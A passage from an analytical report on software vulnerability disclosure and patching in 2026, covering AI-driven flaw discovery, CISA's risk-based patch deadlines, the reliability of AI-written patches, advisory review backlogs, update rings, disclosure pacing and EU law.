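The count of exploited flaws is even less certain for n-day attacks, which begin after disclosure and matter most here. Mosk's estimate for these is a fall of about 20%, but the 95% range runs from a fall of nearly 80% to almost a tripling. The study excludes a doubling of all exploited flaws, but it can't exclude a doubling of those first exploited after disclosure.

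This comparison also stops in May, before disclosures grew fastest. Google's count of exploited flaws runs to August and looks less reassuring, since it rose by about two thirds. But Google's figures have no comparison group, so they can't separate the effect of more disclosures from the effect of attackers becoming more capable for other reasons.

Attackers did not have Mythos Preview during the study. Some used other models, as in the PaperCut campaign, but defenders had the better tool for finding flaws. The results may therefore not hold once attackers have comparable models.

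The Glasswing firms' own security teams detect some of the attacks in the catalogues. Mosk found the same pattern using only CISA's catalogue, so one vendor's reporting habits are less likely to explain the result. Both analyses miss attacks that nobody noticed.

Finally, the study contains no data on whether users installed the patches. It can show that vendors released fixes on time and that recorded exploitation did not rise in proportion to disclosures, but not how many machines were still vulnerable or how many machines attackers broke into through each flaw. Mosk's count includes an exploited flaw once whether it has ten victims or 10,000, so it would not change if slow installation let attackers reach more victims with the same number of flaws.

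### What each side can claim

Supporters of large-scale discovery can say that it found many serious flaws, that vendors fixed reported flaws at their usual speed, and that exploitation did not rise in proportion to the number of flaws found. They can't yet say that it reduced attacks. The share of flaws that attackers exploit has fallen, but that doesn't show that attacks fell. A drop in the number of exploited flaws would support that claim, but the number has not measurably changed.

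Someone who shares Rescorla's doubts can reply that this is a modest benefit, because owners of the Glasswing firms' products had about four times as many published flaws to deal with, and no measured drop in attacks to justify the work of patching them. But the study does not support the claim that the additional disclosures made owners less safe, although it does not rule out a moderate amount of harm.

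In April and May the Glasswing firms disclosed at least 250 more flaws a month than before. Of the 6.5 flaws that attackers used within three months, about 2.5 came under attack only after publication. If that 2.5 had nearly tripled, the most that Mosk's range allows, attackers would have used about five of the 250 additional flaws, so q would be about 2%. Disclosure would still have been worthwhile in the basic example, where the break-even is 8%, but not if attackers would have used only one in 20 of the flaws they found in secret, which lowers the break-even to 0.4%.

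On balance, the evidence counts against the strong conclusion that more discovery makes owners less safe, at least for large vendors in the first months after the launch. It doesn't settle the weak conclusion that extra discovery adds little protection. The most useful figure for testing that would be the number of zero-days in the Glasswing firms' products over the next year or two. If defenders are finding flaws before attackers do, that number should fall relative to the number in other firms' products, even if attackers everywhere become more capable.

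## Ways to speed up the slow steps

Attackers use only about 1% of disclosed flaws, so owners short of labour could gain a lot by patching the dangerous ones first and leaving many of the others for later. In June 2026, CISA ordered US federal civilian agencies to do this.

### Fixing the dangerous flaws first

Many organisations base their patching deadlines on severity scores, so a critical flaw might have a 14-day deadline whichever machine it is on. CISA's *BOD 26-04* (2026), a binding directive dated 10 June, bases deadlines on four questions instead: whether outsiders can reach the machine from a public network, whether the flaw is in the KEV catalogue, whether an attacker can automate every step of the attack, and whether the attacker would gain total or only partial control of the machine. CISA publishes answers to the last three for each CVE, and each agency answers the first for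 each of its own machines. *Understanding and Navigating the Requirements of CISA BOD 26-04* (Netzer, 2026) reproduces the resulting deadlines.

| In KEV | Attack can be automated | Attacker's control | Deadline if publicly exposed | Deadline if not exposed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Total | 3 days, plus check | 3 days, plus check |
| Yes | Yes | Partial | 3 days | 14 days |
| Yes | No | Total | 3 days, plus check | 14 days |
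| Yes | No | Partial | 14 days | 14 days |
| No | Yes | Total | 3 days | 60 days |
| No | Yes | Partial | 14 days | 60 days |
| No | No | Total | 14 days | Next upgrade |
| No | No | Partial | 60 days | Next upgrade |

The "check" is a search for signs that an attacker has already broken in. Inside Privacy's *CISA Releases Binding Operational Directive on Prioritizing Security Updates Based on Risk* explains that "next upgrade" means the machine's next scheduled major upgrade or rebuild. A flaw that meets at least three of the four criteria always has a three-day deadline, even if it is outside the KEV catalogue, so the deadline can apply before a flaw is known to have been exploited.

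Agencies have to meet these deadlines from 7 December 2026, 180 days after the directive, but CISA was already setting short deadlines in October. On Tuesday 27 October, *CISA gives federal agencies until Thursday to address exploited PHP flaws* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported a deadline two days away. CISA listed the Brotli flaw that day too, with a deadline 12 days after the PHP one. Even the PHP deadline fell eight days after the patch, by which time attackers had already made millions of attempts to exploit the flaws.

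At one large agency that CISA examined, only 1% of flaws fell into the three-day group and 60% could wait for the next upgrade, according to CyberScoop's *CISA directive orders agencies to prioritize vulnerability patching in a new way*. The team in the earlier example needed 160 hours a month to test 40 patches, and 320 hours once the number doubled. If it put off 60% of the 80 patches, it would test the other 32 in 128 hours, less than it needed before the surge. It would save less time in practice, because vendors often put urgent and deferrable fixes into the same update. But a single major upgrade may later remove many of the deferred flaws.

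In the earlier example of 100 machines, meeting the three-day deadline would cut exposure from about 2,740 open machine-days to at most 255 over the 90 days after CISA listed the flaw. The 85 machines open at listing would each stay open for no more than three days. An attacker who struck on the day of listing would still reach all 85.

Deferring a fix is also risky, because an intruder already inside a network can reach machines that aren't exposed to the internet. If CISA lists the deferred flaw as exploited, the deadline shortens to 14 days or less, but by then attackers have already used it against someone.

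The method also depends on good data. *Understanding CISA BOD 26-04* (Carpenter, 2026) notes that the records on automation and control have not traditionally covered every CVE, and that few scanning products could use them when the directive came out. More than 17,000 new CVEs appear each month, so keeping those records complete is a large job.

### Whether agencies can meet the deadlines

Chris Butera, who leads CISA's cybersecurity work, said that agencies could meet the three-day deadline and that CISA had rejected a 24-hour one for this reason, according to AFCEA's *CISA Issues Binding Directive on Security Updates to Federal Agencies*. Tod Beardsley of runZero, who used to run CISA's KEV catalogue, said on LinkedIn that he was "dubious" and expected three-day deadlines to be frequent. The law firm Wiley Rein called the timelines "aggressive, bordering on unrealistic" in *CISA Directive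 Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management* (2026).

The practical objections are similar to those seen at the Australian health agency. A column in SC Media argues that government departments run old and custom-built systems that need thorough testing before any change. Carpenter points out that the deadlines include weekends, and that organisations where a board approves each change will struggle. Where the directive requires a check for intruders, staff must do it within the same three days. CISA's guidance tells them to collect evidence before they patch, because a restart can destroy it.

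The nearest compliance data come from an earlier order about cloud security settings. *Watchdog finds most agencies failed to meet CISA cloud security orders* (Starks, 2026) reported that 88 of 102 agencies missed the June 2025 deadline and that 78 still did not comply in February 2026. An agency counted as a failure if it had neglected even one mandatory setting, so these figures may overstate the problem. But the inspector general who collected them concluded that CISA lacks the power to make agencies comply. The 2021 directive that created the KEV catalogue had the same weakness. It required agencies to report their progress but set no penalty for lateness, according to SecurityWeek's *CISA Directs Federal Agencies to Prioritize Security Patches Based on Risk*.

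FedRAMP (2026), the programme that certifies cloud services for federal use, brought forward its new rules on flaws by about six months to match the directive. The rules apply from 7 December, and providers that still don't follow them after 7 March 2027 will lose their certification. Because of this penalty, cloud companies that sell to the government have a stronger reason to meet the deadlines than the agencies that buy from them do.

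### Patches written by AI

Setting better priorities doesn't help owners when the maintainers have no patch to offer, but AI systems can now write patches. The survey *SoK* (2026) concludes that by November 2026 AI agents had found, confirmed and patched flaws in real software without human help. It rates patches from models available only to selected partners as expert work, and patches from public models one grade lower, as "capable".

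Success rates for patches depend on how researchers define success. They usually call a patch plausible if the original attack no longer works and the program still passes its existing tests. Suppose a program has room for file names of only 256 characters, and an attacker can crash it with a name of 300. A patch that rejects names of exactly 300 characters would stop that attack and probably pass every test, but a name of 301 characters would still crash the program. *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks* (2026) warns that a fix that blocks the sample attack but breaks part of a feature can be worse than no fix, because people will believe the flaw is gone.

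In one test that used both kinds of check, few incorrect patches passed. *Vul4Py* (2026) gave AI systems 100 flaws in Python programs, each with a working attack and a set of ordinary tests. The best agent produced 43 patches that passed both checks, and human reviewers confirmed that 41 were correct. Claude Sonnet 4, an older model that had to answer in one attempt without running the program, produced only five that passed. The ability to run the code and try again probably explains much of the difference.

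AI-written patches did worse in other tests, often keeping the program working without removing the flaw. *Why LLMs Fail* (Al-Maamari, 2026) examined 319 AI-written patches for Java programs and found that only 24.8% were fully correct. On a scale from 0 to 1, the patches averaged 0.832 for keeping the program working but only 0.251 for removing the flaw. *Towards Demystifying and Repairing LLM-in-the-Loop Vulnerabilities* (2026), which covers applications built around language models, found that the most common failure was a patch that passed the ordinary tests but left the flaw open. A project that relies on its existing tests would accept such patches, so it also needs to test the attack itself, preferably in several variations.

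AI can do some of this checking. *SoK* cites a test in which an AI judge agreed with careful human reviews of patches 85% of the time. That would be useful for sorting patches, but too many errors would remain if nobody else reviewed the patches.

These percentages also don't show how well today's best models would do on a typical backlog. Some of the models are old, which makes the results look too low. But Sistany points out that the benchmarks use flaws that someone has already located and can reproduce, which are the easiest kind to repair.

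### A new queue after the patch

AI-written fixes are already reaching users. In *Agents on the Patch Path*, Segal, Segal and colleagues (2026) studied the security advisories that GitHub, which hosts much of the world's open-source code, had reviewed by 23 September. They found 448 that cited a code change crediting an AI agent. Nearly all dated from 2026, and by the summer these advisories made up between 6% and 10% of each month's total. The true share of AI-written fixes is uncertain because the credits don't show how much of the code the agent wrote, and some disappear when a project merges a change.

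GitHub took an average of 22.0 days to review these advisories, compared with 19.5 days for others from the same months, a difference that could be due to chance. The wait starts when someone publishes the advisory, usually after the fix is written, so the study can't show whether AI helped people write fixes faster.

The results for all advisories are more worrying. The database gained 10,492 reviewed advisories in less than nine months of 2026, compared with 3,376 to 3,693 in each of the three previous years. For advisories that came directly from a project on GitHub, the median wait for review rose from 0.4 days in January to 41.4 days in September. Segal and colleagues can't establish the cause from the dates alone, but GitHub has blamed the volume of submissions.

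Only reviewed advisories trigger GitHub's automatic warnings to developers who use a flawed component. A developer who relied on those warnings in September could have learned of a flaw about six weeks after attackers could read about it. Writing patches faster would not shorten the review queue and might lengthen it.

### How much time faster patch writing saves

This queue is consistent with Sistany's argument that most of the effort in a repair goes into steps other than writing the patch, though he has no measurements to support it.

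Suppose a maintainer spends ten hours on each fix, and AI then takes over the writing entirely. The maintainer can complete 25% more fixes if writing took two of those hours, or five times as many if it took eight. Even the smaller gain could stop the backlog from growing in some projects. In the queue model, the backlog grew indefinitely when 30 flaws a month needed action and maintainers could fix 25. A 25% increase would raise their capacity to just over 31.

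The evidence on the other steps is mixed. The Brotli fix went unreleased for eight months after it was written, as Sistany would expect. But the security teams of four Linux distributions shipped fixes for the Glasswing firms' flaws in a median of one day, so well-organised teams can adapt and release a patch quickly.

Sistany wants more research into automatic backporting (adapting a fix to older versions) and into predicting what a change will break. He also expects AI to clear the well-understood flaws first, which would leave maintainers with fewer flaws but a larger share of difficult design flaws.

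### Installing updates automatically

Automatic installation removes much of the owner's work. Central tools often update desktop and laptop software, and in the Qualys data, owners typically patched such software within two weeks. They took months to patch a flaw in Cisco routers. Automation doesn't account for all of that difference, because companies are more likely to automate updates that are easy and safe to install.

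A faulty update can also reach everyone quickly, as CrowdStrike's did in 2024. Patching tools can reduce this risk with "update rings", which install a patch on a small group of machines first and on larger groups later. Action1's *CISA BOD 26-04* recommends update rings for meeting CISA's deadlines. Action1 sells a patching tool, but the method is sensible regardless.

Suppose a company patches its 10,000 machines in rings, with 100 on the day of release, 900 the next day and the other 9,000 on the third day after release. If the patch crashes machines, the company sees the first 100 crash and stops the rollout. If 1% of patches have a fault like this, the rings prevent an average of 99 crashes per patch. They also leave machines unpatched for an extra 27,900 machine-days in total (900 × 1 + 9,000 × 3).

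If attackers are already using the flaw and each unpatched machine has a 0.1% chance of being broken into per day, the delay from using rings leads to about 28 extra break-ins. If a break-in costs more than about three and a half times as much as a crash, the company should install the patch everywhere at once. But most flaws are never attacked. If there is only a 1% chance that attackers use the flaw, the expected number of extra break-ins falls to 0.28, and the rings are worth the delay. So a company could use rings for ordinary patches and a much faster schedule for the few flaws with a three-day deadline.

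Rings catch only the faults that appear quickly. Many of the faults in the 2002 data took weeks to appear, so a three-day schedule would have missed them.

AI could help by testing each patch against an owner's own applications, including the old government systems that worry SC Media's columnist. In *Vul4Py*, agents repaired Python programs much better when they could run tests. That is encouraging, but checking whether an update will disrupt a hospital is a different job. An AI system that also installed patches would need administrator rights on every machine. Deployment rings would limit the harm from its mistakes, but they would do little against an attacker who took control of it.

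### Protecting machines before a patch exists

On Monday 7 December, CISA added a flaw in Exchange Server, Microsoft's email software for organisations, to its catalogue, although there was no patch. Agencies had until Thursday to apply an emergency mitigation that Microsoft had switched on over the weekend, according to ThreatRoundup's *CISA Gives Agencies Three Days on the Patchless Exchange Zero-Day* (2026). The mitigation gave owners some protection while Microsoft worked on a patch, but it did not cover people who opened their webmail in a browser's Internet Explorer mode.

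Taking a machine off the public internet protects it against many flaws, including ones nobody has found yet. It also gives an agency more time under CISA's directive. Tenable calculates in *How CISA BOD 26-04 redefines vulnerability management metrics for security leaders* that this step can move 76.7% of a machine's flaws to longer deadlines. The share should be higher according to CISA's table, which gives every flaw outside the KEV catalogue a longer deadline when the machine is no longer exposed. Tenable may have counted only the flaws that move to "next upgrade".

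Giving a machine a longer deadline doesn't make it safer. The PaperCut attacker sometimes needed only five minutes to get from one server to control of the whole Windows network, so the machines behind that server were not safe for long. Kevin Greene of BeyondTrust criticised the directive for ignoring this. He wants owners to remove unnecessary access rights so that an intruder on one machine can't use it to control others. His company sells tools for this, but the advice would also help against stolen passwords, which patches can't fix.

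A school can put its print server behind a remote-access gateway, but some machines, such as a shop's web server, can't be isolated because the public has to use them. The gateway may also have flaws, as attackers showed when they used the PHP flaws against 24 firewalls.

Filters, by contrast, have to recognise an attack to stop it. One stopped the PaperCut attacker in at least one case, but attackers can often rewrite a request to get past a filter. FedRAMP lets cloud companies postpone a full repair if a mitigation stops attackers from automating the attack or reaching the flaw from the internet. That is reasonable as long as someone checks that the mitigation still works, because changing the filter or reconnecting the machine can expose the flaw again.

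### When to report a flaw

Finders can also adjust how quickly they send reports. Anthropic promises to send reports no faster than each project can handle them, though both Anthropic and Google's Project Zero have cut their disclosure deadlines for serious flaws to 30 days.

These two policies are compatible because the deadline starts only when the maintainer receives the report. A finder could hold a flaw for a year and then give the maintainer 30 days to fix it, and an attacker could exploit it throughout that time. Publishing the age of unreported findings would make this delay visible.

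Whether pacing reports is worth the delay depends on how often attackers find the same flaws. If a finder has 1,000 flaws and reports 100 a month, the most the maintainers can fix, the flaws wait about five months on average. Other people would find about 24 of them during the wait at the RAND study's rate of 5.7% a year, or about 110 if AI raised the rate to 25%.

If the finder instead sent all 1,000 at once and published the unfixed ones after 30 days, attackers would learn about 900 flaws that had no patch. About 1% of the Glasswing firms' flaws came under attack only after publication. At that rate, attackers would use nine of the 900, and probably more because owners would have nothing to install. Pacing is therefore better at the old rate of rediscovery unless attackers find and use more than about a third of the flaws that others rediscover. At the higher rate, pacing is better only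 if attackers find and use fewer than about one in 12 of the rediscovered flaws.

Finders can improve on both options by reporting the most dangerous flaws first and sending a tested patch with each one. Setting a longer deadline for the rest would also let them avoid publishing 900 flaws at once.

Vendors could also coordinate their releases better. A joint release of the Brotli fixes would have spared .NET owners their four-day wait. But a joint release requires more people to keep the vulnerability secret beforehand, and the PHP details leaked even before the project's own release.

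### What European law requires

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act covers hardware and software products sold in the EU. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to report flaws that attackers are actively exploiting, as well as severe security incidents. According to Sistany, they have to send an early warning within 24 hours and a fuller notification within 72. The reporting duty also applies to products that were already on the market. The requirements on patching and repair start on 11 December 2027.

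Early warnings could help authorities respond to attacks sooner, but they don't directly make anyone write or install a patch. About half of the exploited flaws in Mosk's long sample were already under attack when the vendor published them. Faster reporting would help most with these flaws, if the warning led the vendor to release a patch or mitigation sooner.

Sistany's main objection is that knowing about a flaw doesn't trigger a manufacturer's duty to report it. A company can find a serious flaw, rate it, decide not to fix it and sell the product anyway, without having to report the flaw until someone uses it in an attack. Other European laws have similar triggers, such as the data protection rules, which require a report after a breach of personal data. Sistany expects the duties that take effect in 2027 to require manufacturers to follow a procedure for handling flaws, but not to fix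 any particular flaw before a release. A court could still examine a company's decision not to fix a flaw if someone harmed by a defective product sued.

A company could avoid a duty to report every known flaw by not looking for flaws. Sistany argues that such a duty would need a record that the company doesn't control. CISA has something like this for federal agencies, since CVE records are public and CISA scans the agencies' internet-facing systems itself. Nobody outside a software company has a comparable view of its internal list of flaws.

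The Act applies to manufacturers and the directive to federal agencies, so neither requires private owners to install fixes. CISA encourages everyone else to follow the directive, and Wiley Rein expects similar terms to appear in government contracts. The firm also warns that people may mistake the deadlines for a schedule every organisation should follow. That would be a problem for a company that has no way to decide which flaws it can defer.

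### Small owners and unsupported devices

A dentist's office with ten computers will not sort flaws by CISA's four questions, but it does benefit from automatic updates and from cloud services that the provider patches. The FedRAMP rules may therefore help small firms more than the directive those rules follow, because a provider that patches a shared service faster for the government usually does so for its other customers too. Small owners can also switch off remote access they don't use, which takes little time and doesn't require a scanner.

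AI-written patches reach these owners only if the vendor tests and releases them, and nobody is responsible for doing this once the vendor has abandoned a product. Exchange 2016 and 2019 have the same flaw as the current version, but Microsoft no longer supports them and will not patch it. Owners of old PHP versions had no ready-made fix in October either.

If patches cost less to write, some vendors could be persuaded to support old products for longer. Otherwise, owners can isolate the machine or replace it. A company can put an old email server behind a gateway that filters attacks, but a home router usually has nothing in front of it to do this. Its owner has to buy a new one, and may not know that support for the old one has ended.
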